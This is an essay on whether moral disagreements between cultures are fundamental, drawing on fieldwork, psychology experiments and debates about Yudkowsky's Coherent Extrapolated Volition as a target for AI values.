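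Values also affect institutions. Muthukrishna argues that institutions work only where people hold the norms that support them, and gives the example of Liberia, which adopted many American institutions without becoming one of the world's most successful countries. Liberia's difficulties have many other possible explanations. But if he is right, countries whose citizens differ modestly in their values may not be able to use each other's laws.

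Finally, one disagreement can matter more than all the others together. Suppose two countries have identical answers to 99 questions, but on the last one everybody in the first country thinks a family may kill a daughter who has dishonoured it, and everybody in the second thinks this is murder. The average between-country share is 1%, but no one would call the countries morally alike because of that figure. In practice, opinion about honour killing is probably divided wherever it occurs, as Schwitzgebel suspects, but an average over many questions would still give that question no more weight than one about thrift.

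Lewontin could reasonably count each gene equally, because he wanted to know about a typical gene. For values, it would make more sense to give more weight to the questions people care about most. But an American libertarian and a devout Malaysian might choose different weights, and the measured distance between their countries would depend on whose weights we used.

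## Do moral disagreements survive agreement on the facts?

We cannot tell from survey percentages whether a disagreement is fundamental, because people can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose 59% of people in country A and 31% in country B approve of caning schoolchildren. If the countries are the same size, the difference between them accounts for 8% of the variation in people's answers. The table shows two ways these percentages could arise.

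| | Think caning improves behaviour | Approval among those who think so | Approval among those who don't | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, country A | 70% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Case 1, country B | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| Case 2, country A | 50% | 90% | 28% | 59% |
| Case 2, country B | 50% | 52% | 10% | 31% |

In case 1, people who agree about whether caning works are equally likely to approve of it in both countries, so the disagreement between the countries is derived. In case 2, the belief that caning works is equally common in both countries, but people who agree about its effects still judge it differently depending on where they live, so that disagreement may be fundamental. Case 1 may also involve fundamental disagreement within each country, since a fifth of the people who think caning works still disapprove of it.

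To find out whether a moral disagreement is fundamental, we have to compare people who agree on the facts. This is difficult because many factual beliefs may be relevant, and some may be results of the moral judgment rather than reasons for it. For example, a teacher who approves of caning because she values obedience may come to believe that it works.

Philosophers study this question mainly because widespread fundamental disagreement would count against some forms of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths we can discover. They have looked closely at a few disagreements and tried to rule out explanations other than fundamental disagreement, one at a time.

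### Explaining disagreements away

A defusing explanation is an attempt to show that a moral disagreement derives from something else, such as different factual beliefs, different circumstances, partiality or faulty reasoning. Peter Caven discusses several examples in his doctoral thesis, *Moral Disagreement – A Psychological Account and the Political Implications* (2015).

Among the Akan of West Africa, a man may not have sex with his mother's sister's child, but people encourage him to have sex with his father's sister's child. The Akan believe that people inherit their blood from their mothers and a spiritual essence from their fathers, so only the mother's sister's child is his blood relative. Someone with a different theory of heredity could share the Akan objection to sex between blood relatives and yet forbid both relationships or neither.

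The Ik of Uganda may differ from other peoples in their circumstances rather than their values. In 1972, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that they turned children out of the house at about the age of three and left elderly relatives to starve. He had visited during a severe famine, and people who would look after their parents in better times might abandon them to survive. However, he also saw the Ik laugh at the suffering of the weak, so they didn't seem to be acting reluctantly out of necessity. Other researchers have disputed whether his account was representative, so the Ik are poor evidence for either view.

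Partiality may explain why ancient slave owners accepted slavery. They had a strong interest in believing Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature. Caven adds that we should appeal to partiality only when we can identify an interest that would bias people. Otherwise, each side in any dispute could dismiss the other as self-serving.

Similarly, Doris and Stich (2012) point out in *As a Matter of Fact* that to attribute a disagreement to faulty reasoning, we need evidence of the fault that is independent of the disputed judgment. If our only evidence that people reason badly is that they disagree with us, we have not explained the disagreement.

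### Brandt among the Hopi

The American philosopher Richard Brandt complained that anthropologists rarely recorded enough about people's beliefs to explain their moral judgments. So he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest and published the results in 1954. He wanted to know whether the Hopi and white Americans would still disagree if everyone was impartial, fully and vividly aware of the facts, and free from abnormal states of mind such as insanity, exhaustion or depression.

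Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. The elders knew about this and did not think it was wrong. One informant told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this."

Brandt expected most white Americans to find the practice cruel, and looked for a factual belief that would explain the difference. He considered whether the Hopi thought that birds feel no pain or are rewarded in an afterlife, but they held neither belief. If anything, they regarded animals as closer to human beings than white Americans did, which should have made them more concerned. Brandt concluded that the two groups had a "basic difference of attitude", though he warned that ethnographic evidence is uncertain.

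The other defusing explanations don't seem to work either. The elders may have benefited a little because the game kept children busy, but many other games would have done the same. Caven finds nothing in the Hopi's circumstances that would make a bird's suffering matter less. The Hopi also probably didn't lack vivid awareness of the suffering, since they saw the birds die. Such a lack might better explain why many Americans accept slaughterhouses, which they rarely see.

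Whether the Hopi elders were impartial depends on what impartiality requires. They were impartial if that means being willing to apply the same rule to everyone in the same situation. If it means giving an animal's suffering as much weight as a human's, they were not, but neither are most Americans. The stricter definition also assumes an answer to the moral question that divides the two groups.

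### The same act or a different one?

In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argues that Brandt could not have shown that the Hopi and white Americans were judging the same act. She draws on the psychologists Karl Duncker and Solomon Asch, who held that people everywhere follow the same laws when they value things but may understand the same behaviour differently. Duncker's example is a society where people kill their elderly parents. If they do it to spare them a slow death or give them a happier afterlife, the killing does not mean to them what the murder of an innocent person means to us. Moody-Adams argues that an outsider can never be sure of having fully understood such a meaning.

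Duncker and Asch were right about many disagreements. The Fore, for instance, thought that eating a dead relative was kinder than leaving the body to worms. But on Moody-Adams's account, the meaning of an act includes people's feelings about it as well as their beliefs about its causes and effects. This makes the theory almost impossible to refute. If making a bird suffer horrifies one group and leaves another indifferent, we can say the act means different things to them, but that difference in feeling may be exactly what we would call a difference in values.

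We can test the theory if we limit an act's meaning to what people believe about it. Brandt did this by asking about pain and the afterlife. He may have missed another relevant belief, but nobody has suggested a convincing one. Caven adds that people from different cultures understand each other well enough to trade and negotiate, and that anthropologists are generally confident they can recognise a difference in values after enough time in a society. He also cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who thinks it would be odd if cultures could differ enormously in how they interpret the world but not at all in what they value.

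Moody-Adams also objects that Brandt treated Americans as if they all felt the same way about animals. Western parents often give children pets that the children can't look after, and many people are untroubled by factory farms. Brandt also interviewed only a few Hopi, so he could have missed some who disapproved of the game.

This is a good reason to doubt that Brandt found a large difference between the Hopi and other Americans. As Caven replies, Brandt needed only a difference in how common each attitude was, but Brandt did not measure that. However, the objection does not show that the moral disagreement comes from a disagreement about the facts. If many Americans are as indifferent to a bird's pain as the Hopi elders were, Americans who agree that birds feel pain disagree with each other about how much it matters. The disagreement may still be fundamental but lie mostly within cultures,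 as Schwitzgebel would expect.

### Honour in the American South

John Doris, Stephen Stich and Alexandra Plakias have tried to make a stronger case than Brandt's, using psychological experiments as well as fieldwork. Their main example comes from Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen's 1996 book on violence among white Americans. Nisbett and Cohen argue that the South has a culture of honour, in which a man who doesn't answer an insult forcefully looks weak. They trace it to herders who settled there from remote parts of Britain. Animals are easier to steal than farmland, so where the law was weak, a herder needed a reputation for hitting back.

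Homicide records fit this account. White men in the South were much more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings that began with an argument, but no more likely to be involved in killings during a robbery or other felony. Among southern whites, homicide rates were also higher in areas better suited to herding than to farming. But few people kill anyone, and the records do not include other people's opinions of those who did.

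Nisbett and Cohen compared how people react to an insult. They recruited white male students from the North and South at the University of Michigan and told them that saliva samples would be used to measure blood sugar. As each student walked down a narrow corridor, a man working for the researchers bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Afterwards, levels of cortisol (associated with stress) and testosterone (associated with aggression) rose sharply in the southerners and changed much less in the northerners. This suggests that the insult upset the southerners more, but not that they thought violence would be justified.

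The researchers also wrote to hundreds of employers as a man from Michigan who was looking for work and had one criminal conviction. In one version of the letter, he had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée, laughed in his face and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a vehicle when his family needed money. Judging by the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than northern employers were, but no more sympathetic to the thief. One southerner told the killer that anyone could have ended up in his situation, and invited him to visit.

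Partiality probably doesn't explain the replies, because an employer gains little from being kind to a stranger who has killed someone. The letter about theft also makes it unlikely that southern employers were more forgiving of criminals in general. There is no independent evidence that southerners reason badly about violence.

Different factual beliefs are harder to rule out. Doris and Stich argue that people in both regions would agree that the man's fiancée had been unfaithful and that "asshole" is an insult. But they may disagree about what happens to a man who ignores an insult. A southerner might expect others to bully such a man, and might be right if the neighbours think badly of men who don't fight back. In Nisbett and Cohen's surveys, southerners were more likely to call a man who didn't fight back "not much of a man".

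If so, different circumstances would partly explain the disagreement. Caven rejects explanations of this kind because herding has almost disappeared from the South and its economy is no longer very different from the North's. But other people's expectations are also part of a man's circumstances, and they can persist after herding has declined. The letters are some evidence against this explanation, since the applicant was from Michigan, though southern employers may have imagined the fight in a southern bar.

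Doris and Stich acknowledge that southerners might give up the code of honour if they fully appreciated how much violence it causes. They think anyone who expects this has the burden of proof. But if we want to know whether the disagreement is fundamental, we shouldn't assume either answer. We would need to show people the evidence about violence and see whether their judgments changed.

The philosopher Brian Leiter objects that southern employers may have found the killing easier to excuse without thinking it was right. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser extend the objection to the surveys. In one, 80% of southerners and 65% of northerners strongly agreed that a man has the right to kill to defend his family. In another, 19% of southerners and 13% of northerners thought violence was "extremely justified" in response to various insults. The other northerners may still have agreed, but less strongly.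 Caven replies that these differences of degree still suggest that southerners care more about honour and less about peace, and that such differences would lead to opposite verdicts in closer cases.

Even if this disagreement is fundamental, it is small compared with the disagreement within each region. If we count the regions equally, the difference between them accounts for about 3% of the variation in whether people strongly agreed about defending one's family, and less than 1% of the variation in whether they thought violence was extremely justified.

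### The magistrate and the mob

Doris and Plakias also rely on a study by Kaiping Peng, Doris, Shaun Nichols and Stich that compared American students of European descent with Chinese students. The students read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities quickly punish someone, people will riot and many will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man.

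Most of the Americans thought this was wrong. The Chinese students were more likely to think it was right, and to hold the potential rioters responsible for what happened to the innocent man. Some students in each group disagreed with the majority.

The researchers asked the students whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would cause suffering, and found no significant differences between the groups' answers. None of the students had anything to gain from either verdict. The study is better evidence than Brandt's fieldwork in one respect, because everyone was judging the same written story.

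However, people can fill in a story's missing details differently. An American might suspect that the truth would come out and cause an even worse riot, or that officials who frame one man will frame others. A Chinese student might have more confidence that the plan would work. The two questions about suffering would not reveal such differences. Fitzpatrick (2014) also lists the results as unpublished data in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, which makes them hard to check.

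Fitzpatrick also sees some agreement in the results. The Chinese students would have had no reason to blame the townspeople for the innocent man's punishment unless they thought punishing him was bad. Both groups apparently cared about his freedom and about peace in the town, but disagreed about which should come first.

### Judgments without reflection

Fitzpatrick's main objection is that neither the honour studies nor the story of the magistrate tested what people would think after careful reflection. He relies partly on a theory Stich himself developed with Chandra Sripada. On their account, children automatically pick up the norms of the people around them. When they later see someone break one, they are aware of their verdict and feeling, but not of the process that produced them.

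The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people often condemn sex between consenting adult siblings but can't explain why. They usually keep their judgment even after they run out of reasons.

Many philosophers think we should reason about morality by a method called reflective equilibrium. We begin with judgments we feel fairly sure of, look for principles that explain them, and revise the judgments, the principles or both until they fit with each other and with everything else we believe. The students and employers had probably not done anything like this. Their answers were starting points for such reasoning, so we can't infer that they would still have disagreed afterwards.

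Stich thinks moral disagreements between cultures would probably survive careful reflection, because people start with different judgments and he expects reflection mostly to make those judgments more consistent. Fitzpatrick replies that reflection might change much more if people's beliefs had to support and explain each other, not just avoid contradiction. Scientific findings about what people need might also rule out some moral views, and experience of other ways of life might change people's minds. But Fitzpatrick thinks philosophers have not described this method of reflection precisely enough for anyone to know whether the disagreements would survive it.

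This objection applies equally to moral agreement. If people everywhere condemn unprovoked violence, they may simply have absorbed similar norms, and some might change their minds after thinking about it. The studies therefore give some evidence of disagreements that survive agreement on the most obvious facts, but we don't know whether they would survive better reasoning.

For this reason, Leiter thinks disputes among philosophers, such as the one between utilitarians and Kantians, are better evidence of fundamental disagreement. These disputes suggest that people can still disagree after reflection, but they provide little evidence about differences between cultures.

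### Shared values with different weights

Caven defends a position between the deep and shallow views. He thinks people in different cultures recognise much the same values but weigh them differently, and that people within a culture also differ in this way, though less.

Caven begins with conflicts between one person's values. In an example from Plato, a friend lends you a weapon, goes mad and asks for it back. You would probably refuse, because preventing a murder matters more than keeping a promise, but you might still feel bad about breaking your word. Caven takes such feelings as evidence that people care about each value separately and weigh one against another. If so, two people who agree about everything that would happen could still reach opposite verdicts by weighing the values differently.

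The Tiv, a farming people in Nigeria, seem to give family loyalty more weight than most people in the West do. In the Tiv courts that Paul and Laura Bohannan studied, witnesses were supposed to present their relatives in a good light, and revealing a damaging truth about them was a serious wrong. Elders settled marital disputes in whatever way would least disturb the community. Westerners value family loyalty too, and might sympathise with a mother who lied in court to save her son from life in prison. But few would condemn her for telling the truth. Some Tiv may privately have felt the same way, despite the norm.

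People can disagree about how bad an act is and still agree about whether to do it in some cases. Suppose one person thinks framing an innocent man is as bad as 5 deaths, and another thinks it is as bad as 50. Both would refuse to frame him to prevent a riot that would kill 3 people, and both would frame him to prevent one that would kill 100. They would disagree only if the riot would kill between 5 and 50 people.

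The same is true of whole populations. Suppose people within each of two countries differ in how much harm a riot would have to cause before they would frame the man. Their thresholds follow bell curves with the same spread, and the countries' averages are half a standard deviation apart. If the harm is halfway between the two averages, about 60% of people in one country and 40% in the other would frame him. If the harm is two standard deviations greater than that, the figures rise to about 99% and 96%. Researchers who study difficult dilemmas may therefore find more disagreement than they would in a random sample of moral decisions.

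Not everyone weighs values in this way. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe refused even to argue with people who would consider framing the innocent. Someone with her view may care as much as anyone about preventing deaths, but think that no riot is bad enough to justify framing someone. Peng and colleagues' story can't separate Americans who agree with Anscombe from those who would frame the man to save a larger number of people. Researchers would have to vary the number of deaths to tell them apart.

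People may also give some considerations no weight at all. Caven cites research by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser in which some rural Maya did not seem to draw the moral distinction between causing harm and allowing it that people in most cultures draw. We could say that these Maya give the distinction a weight of zero, or that the Hopi elders gave a bird's suffering a weight close to zero. But if a weight can be zero, every culture shares every value by definition. The claim that cultures share values is informative only if each shared value noticeably affects people's judgments everywhere.

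### Different weights within a culture

Temperament probably explains some of the differences in how much weight people give to moral values. *Evolution and Moral Diversity* (Dean 2012) draws mainly on research into political attitudes, because psychologists have paid less attention to how individual differences affect moral judgment. Haidt and Jesse Graham found that American liberals rate care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives give all five similar importance. Liberals also tend to score higher on openness to new experiences, and conservatives on conscientiousness. These traits are fairly stable through life and partly inherited.

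Dean suggests that evolution preserved a mixture of temperaments because none was best in every situation. A person who readily trusts others may do well when food is plentiful and a failed partnership does little harm, but a cautious person may do better when food is scarce. How well a temperament works also depends on how everyone else behaves. If he is right, we should expect people in every culture to differ in how they weigh values, which would help explain why so much of the variation is within countries. But this is speculative, and the link between personality and politics might not be the same everywhere.

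Temperament can also affect moral judgments by shaping factual beliefs. Someone who frightens easily may come to see the world as dangerous, and therefore support strict authority. In an experiment that Dean describes, liberals and conservatives considered an imaginary society. Both leaned towards conservative views when the researchers said that it was dangerous, or that people there reliably got what they deserved. When the evidence was ambiguous, they disagreed along the usual lines. Some of their disagreement about real societies may therefore come from different factual beliefs, even if temperament makes those beliefs hard to change.

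Moral views can differ by social class within the same city. Doris and Stich describe a study by Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. The researchers asked participants about offensive but harmless acts, such as a man having sex with a dead chicken before he cooks and eats it. Poorer and less educated people were more likely to say someone should stop or punish him, and less likely to accept such behaviour in a country where it was customary. If they believed the act was harmless, they and the wealthier participants must have disagreed about whether an act can be wrong without harming anyone.

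### Is a difference in weights deep?

People who share all the same values can still disagree fundamentally about how much weight each value deserves. If two people would weigh honour and peace differently even under ideal conditions, it would be a mistake to call their disagreement shallow because both care about honour and peace, since they disagree only about the weights. But the surveys about honour suggest that such differences may lie mostly within cultures.

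Such a difference is harder to settle when people apply the weights in more areas of life. If the Tiv put family first only in court, they and their neighbours could keep separate courts and agree about everything else. If they put family first wherever it conflicts with fairness to strangers, the same disagreement would recur over who gets a job, who pays taxes and whether to report a brother to the police.

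## Would reflection bring cultures together or drive them apart?

Some proposals for combining people's values use what people would want after learning more and thinking longer, rather than what they want now. Under such a proposal, the Tiv and their neighbours would need different treatment only if they still disagreed about family loyalty after that process.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal of the same name for an AI much more intelligent than its makers. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they were better informed, better at reasoning and more like the person they wish to be. The AI would estimate this for everyone alive and act only where the extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough.

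In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, while his volition is to have box B. Most people would say that handing him the empty box doesn't help him.

Yudkowsky was tentative about the idea and wrote that he might scrap it within a year. A later article on the website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, still describes it as the ideal goal, but far too difficult for anyone's first attempt.

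### What each clause could change

Yudkowsky lists four ways people would change in the extrapolation. Each change could remove some disagreements between cultures and leave others.

| We would want this if we... | A disagreement it could remove | A disagreement it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | One people won't eat cows because a cow may be somebody's grandmother | Two people agree that birds feel pain but not about how much it matters |
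| "thought faster" | Two villages fight over a well because neither has thought of a way to share it | Two people follow the same argument to the end, and only one accepts its premise |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | A man avenges insults but wishes he could let them pass | A man avenges insults and is proud of it |
| "had grown up farther together" | Two peoples misread each other's customs as rude | Two peoples know each other well and still want different marriage laws |

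Learning the facts can also widen a disagreement. In the second caning example, the belief that caning works was equally common in both countries. If everyone learned that it works, approval would rise to 90% in country A and 52% in country B. The gap would grow from 28 points to 38, and the between-country share from 8% to 18%. If everyone learned that it doesn't work, the gap would shrink to 18 points.

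Shared mistakes can hide disagreements. Two peoples might both refuse a food because they think it is poisonous, though only one of them also thinks it is unclean. If they learned that the food was safe, they would start to disagree about eating it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third clause with a story about Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

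Some critics in online debates about Yudkowsky's work think, contrary to him, that our actions reveal our values better than our ideals do. One of them adds that people who believe they have worked out their deepest values are often the most confused about them. Others reply that most people have never considered the relevant arguments, so we can learn little from their actions about what they would want if they had. Whether we judge values by actions or ideals matters when we compare cultures, because people learn many of their ideals from their culture. A boy raised among southern herders might wish he were quicker to answer an insult, while a boy from a Quaker family might wish he were slower. If each became more like the person he wished to be, they would end up further apart.

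The fourth clause is there because people never form their opinions alone. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate what someone would become in a padded cell, and he hoped that contact with other people would make everyone kinder. But growing up together can create agreement as well as reveal agreement that was already there. If Greek and Callatian children had gone to the same schools, they might all have come to want whichever funeral rite the schools taught.

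### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far we can trust an extrapolation, and calls them ad hoc.

Spread is unpredictability. If the best prediction is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has some spread.

Muddle is self-contradiction. Yours is muddled if you wouldn't want the banana once you had it but would complain if you didn't get it.

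Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. You would readily accept a short-distance wish once you heard the explanation. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious to you only after long education and argument. A long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to you.

Variation in people's verdicts is easy to confuse with disagreement. Suppose each person in one country has a 60% chance of deciding, after reflection, that family comes before fairness to strangers, and each person in another country has a 40% chance. About 4% of the variation in verdicts would then lie between the countries. The other 96% would lie within them, but it would not come from differences between citizens, since everyone in a country started with the same chances and could have ended up on either side.

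The wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But someone unsure what kind of person to become may also be unsure about millions of later decisions.

The further reflection would move people from their current views, the harder it is to check whether cultures would agree. If the change is small, we can tell a Hopi elder or a Michigan student what we think they would want on reflection and ask whether they accept it. If the two would agree only after their views had changed a great deal, neither could confirm that the conclusion was theirs.

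### Reasons to expect agreement

Yudkowsky thinks many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts, poor solutions to problems, or impulses that would matter less if we were the people we wish we were. Philosophers look for similar defusing explanations, but he expects the AI to find them.

His other reason is that when we add up everybody's wishes, hatreds tend to cancel out while kind wishes reinforce each other. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone.

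Whether goodwill outweighs hatred depends on whom people hate. Suppose there are ten peoples of equal size. Each wishes all ten well with a strength of 1 and hates one rival with a strength of 5. If each people is hated by exactly one other, the total for each is 10 − 5, or +5, so goodwill outweighs hatred for all ten. But if nine of the peoples all hate the tenth, its total is 10 − 45, or −35. Even where goodwill outweighs hatred, the enemies still disagree, but their hatred no longer changes the outcome.

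Yudkowsky's argument in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) starts from human psychology. He imagines Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, and Sally, who thinks it is right. Each believes that most people would agree with them if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments. At most one of them is correct. Bob could be mistaken about what his own morality implies. He may wrongly think that a fetus is aware of the outside world, or be confused about what consciousness is. He may also have rejected his Christian upbringing as a guide to morals without noticing that it still affects his judgment.

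Yudkowsky accepts that Bob and Sally might differ so much that no fact or argument could settle their disagreement, but he advises against assuming this about other humans. On Yudkowsky's account, even a psychopath shares our moral outlook if, with full information, he would choose to take a pill that made him care about others.

One reader replied by asking whether Yudkowsky would tell a gay man that, if fully informed, he would take a pill to change his orientation. People don't always see their differences from the majority as defects. A Tiv elder might likewise learn everything a judge in London knows about courts and still not wish to care less about his family. The philosopher Richard Chappell also objected that some people are too stubborn to be persuaded by any fact or argument. If Bob is one of them, what he would believe after hearing everything is a poor guide to whether he is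 right.

Arbital's account is more cautious than the post about Bob and Sally. On this account, it is unlikely that all human beings are implicitly asking the same moral questions, and two people's extrapolated volitions may conflict. Because people share a psychology, their extrapolated volitions probably overlap a lot, but the overlap may not include sex, religion and family authority, on which cultures now differ most.

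### Al-Qaeda and Archimedes

Yudkowsky also makes an argument about what rival groups could accept before anyone knows how reflection would turn out. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are good enough to build a powerful AI and careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They want Islam to triumph, but they worry that they may have misunderstood it and could ruin its future.

One of them asks what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building such an AI. Telling him to study the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't listen. They need advice that each side could accept from the other. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to distrust his present self, to work out what he would want if he knew more and thought better, and to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. They should then follow the same advice. Because only about a quarter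 of the world is Muslim, they would also ask him to extrapolate far enough that, as they expect, everyone else would see the truth of Islam.

Yudkowsky and the programmers could therefore agree on a procedure while expecting opposite results. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but are both happy to let experiments decide. Electrons have a mass, so good experiments should lead both physicists to the same number, but there may be no moral view that both al-Qaeda and Yudkowsky would reach. In that case, they agree on the procedure only because at least one of them is wrong about where it leads.

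*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post on a discussion site for Yudkowsky's readers, rejects the argument for another reason. Its author would prefer al-Qaeda to extrapolate all of humanity, but doesn't think this obliges anyone else to do the same. We can judge that al-Qaeda's chosen few would be worse than humanity as a whole and that some other group would be better. The post suggests Nobel Prize winners, who are few, distinguished and fairly alike, so their wishes should conflict less. As one commenter replied, laureates stand out mainly for intelligence, which the extrapolation would give everyone anyway, and great science may have little to do with good character. Most laureates also come from a few rich countries, so choosing them would reduce disagreement between cultures mainly by leaving most cultures out.

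Someone in the same online debates asked what Archimedes should have done if he could have built a powerful AI while the Romans were besieging Syracuse. He might have thought that the fate of humanity depended on whether his city's extrapolated volition or Rome's prevailed. Few people today could name a philosophical difference between the two cities, and our own disagreements may look just as small in two thousand years.

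We have forgotten those differences partly because Rome won, and a difference can matter a great deal to the people living with it even if it is later forgotten. The example is better evidence that errors common to a whole age may do more harm than the differences between its cultures. Greeks and Romans both kept slaves, which is the mistake that most troubles us now, and slavery would have survived if Archimedes had programmed in either city's values at the time. Arbital makes a similar point about ancient Greeks who might have told an AI to pursue glorious deaths in battle. The possible harm from shared errors is a reason to extrapolate even if cultures would never fully agree.

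### Everyday manners and final ideals

Stuart Armstrong argues in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that reflection would push people apart. He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. We can't predict from their beliefs whether they are polite to waiters or kind to their friends, but we can predict more about how they vote and which charities they support. If each had complete power over the universe, we could predict almost everything from their beliefs, and each one's ideal world would be hellish for the others.

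People agree most about daily life and least about final ideals. Armstrong thinks that if we became more like the people we wish we were, our ideals would have more influence, so agreement would get harder the further we extrapolated our values. He would first find what people have in common now and extrapolate only that.

Survey evidence only partly fits this. People in most countries rank abstract values such as benevolence and conformity in much the same order, and disagree more about particular questions such as whether divorce is justifiable. Abstraction by itself doesn't seem to divide people. But the surveys don't ask how respondents would redesign the universe, and two people who both rank benevolence first might redesign it very differently.

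Armstrong's order of steps also has a drawback. If Greeks and Romans had begun with the values they shared, they would have begun by accepting slavery and had to hope that the later extrapolation removed it.

A reply to Armstrong, apparently from Yudkowsky, says that the extrapolation should mostly bypass ideology. The AI would give a fundamentalist accurate expectations about what would happen and see what they chose in concrete situations they would have to live in, rather than tell them that God doesn't exist and predict an angry argument. The reply leaves open how much weight to give people's stated decisions and how much to give their urges. Relying mainly on urges would reduce the influence of creeds, even those people have devoted their lives to.

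Another commenter pointed out that people have become more cooperative over history, and expected this trend to make agreement easier. But others observed that people can behave alike to keep the peace long before their values become alike.

### How small differences could grow

Suppose two people each decide how to divide all of humanity's resources between honouring the dead and exploring the stars. One gives honouring the dead a weight of 0.55 and exploration 0.45, and the other reverses the weights.

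Suppose two people each divide their resources between honouring the dead and one other aim. One gives honouring the dead a weight of 55%, and the other gives it 45%. If every extra unit spent on either aim is worth as much as the last, each person does best by spending everything on the aim they weight more, so a small difference in values produces opposite worlds. But if each doubling of spending on an aim adds the same amount of value, each person does best by dividing resources in proportion to their weights. The first person would then spend 55% on honouring the dead, and the second would spend 45% on it.

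Even when they choose opposite worlds, neither would find the other's choice terrible. The first person values a world devoted entirely to exploration at 0.45 and their own ideal at 0.55, so by their standards the other's choice is 82% as good. Armstrong's hells arise only when someone actively objects to what another person wants, as a libertarian objects to a planned economy.

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* acknowledges that things which normally go together often stop doing so at extremes, so people may disagree more about extreme possibilities than about familiar ones. It also gives four reasons for optimism. Human brains are very similar, and people have already converged a good deal on morality, although they now live very differently from their distant ancestors. Rivals can also trade. Finally, many of our wishes concern our own lives rather than how the whole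 universe should be, so people could often live differently from one another.

Reflection could also preserve differences by accident, if its result depends on which arguments people hear first. Suppose a woman hears about the runaway trolley first and decides that saving more lives justifies killing one person. When she then hears about the magistrate and the mob, she may feel she must accept framing the innocent man. Her sister hears about the magistrate first, decides that nobody may sacrifice an innocent person, and later refuses to pull the lever. Both have made their judgments consistent. If one country's schools taught the trolley first and another's taught the magistrate first, the countries could end up disagreeing even if their people began with the same values.

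The result may also depend on whom people reflect with. Suppose people rate, from 0 to 10, how far family should come before strangers. Country A averages 4.5 and country B averages 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2 in each, so differences between the countries account for 6% of the variation. Now suppose reflection pushes everyone above 5 up to 10 and everyone below 5 down to 0. Suppose also that people who reflect in a group start by talking until they all hold the group's average view.

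| How people reflect | People in A who end at 10 | People in B who end at 10 | Between-country share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40% | 60% | 4% |
| With their own country | None | All | 100% |
| With both countries together | All or none | The same as in A | No variation left |

When people reflect alone, the gap between the countries' averages doubles from 1 point to 2, but the share of disagreement that is between countries falls, because disagreement within each country grows proportionally more. When each country reflects by itself, the modest difference between the two becomes total disagreement. When the two countries reflect together, they agree completely, but their joint average is exactly 5, so a trivial event would decide what they agree on.

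Yudkowsky foresaw something like this. He thought that different reasonable ways of starting the extrapolation might lead to different final answers, and that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could affect the outcome. This didn't trouble him much, so long as all the possible outcomes were good. But he may not agree with al-Qaeda's programmers about which outcomes are good.

### If only a fifth of people are kind

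Yudkowsky also asks what would happen if only 20% of the world's people cared about being nice, or would come to care after reflection. We might overestimate this share from history, because everyone likes to remember and retell famous acts of kindness, even if most people are selfish.

Selfish people would not vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings, since only the kind minority would object. They might even vote to exclude that minority from later decisions. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility". He doubts that most people lack any wish to be better, and the wish seems universal across cultures, but he calls his own reasoning on this point worthless.

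Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, notes that people who worry about AI systems' values, and doubt that an AI would use great power well after reflection, can come to have the same doubt about other humans.

Such a division need not follow cultural lines. If 20% of people in every country were kind, none of the variation in kindness would lie between countries. If the figures were 30% in one country and 10% in another, only 6% of it would. Separating the countries would do little to protect anyone who feared the selfish majority, because most people in each country would still be selfish.

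### Learning from people who change their minds

Nobody has observed an extrapolated volition, so the evidence comes from ordinary people who learn, argue or move. Some of it suggests that agreeing on the facts brings people's moral views closer together. In the experiment Dean describes, American liberals and conservatives both leaned towards conservative views when researchers told them that an imaginary society was dangerous. The experiment tests only a small part of what "knew more" would involve, and it used an invented society and participants from one country.

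Over recent decades, people in many countries have become richer and better informed, yet Jackson and Medvedev found that average views in different countries moved apart on questions such as homosexuality. Hong Kong and Canada both became more accepting of homosexuality, but Canada changed faster. If Hong Kong continued at its own pace, it would reach Canada's 2020 level in about forty more years. The widening gap could mean the two places are heading for different views, or approaching the same view at different speeds.

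Moral changes over centuries give more hope that reflection would bring cultures together. Yudkowsky points to the end of slavery and of segregated buses in the United States, and expects our descendants to be as shocked by something we now think harmless as we are by those practices. Such changes suggest that moral views can improve, at least by our standards. But societies also copy the powerful and conquer the weak, so their views can converge without anyone reflecting.

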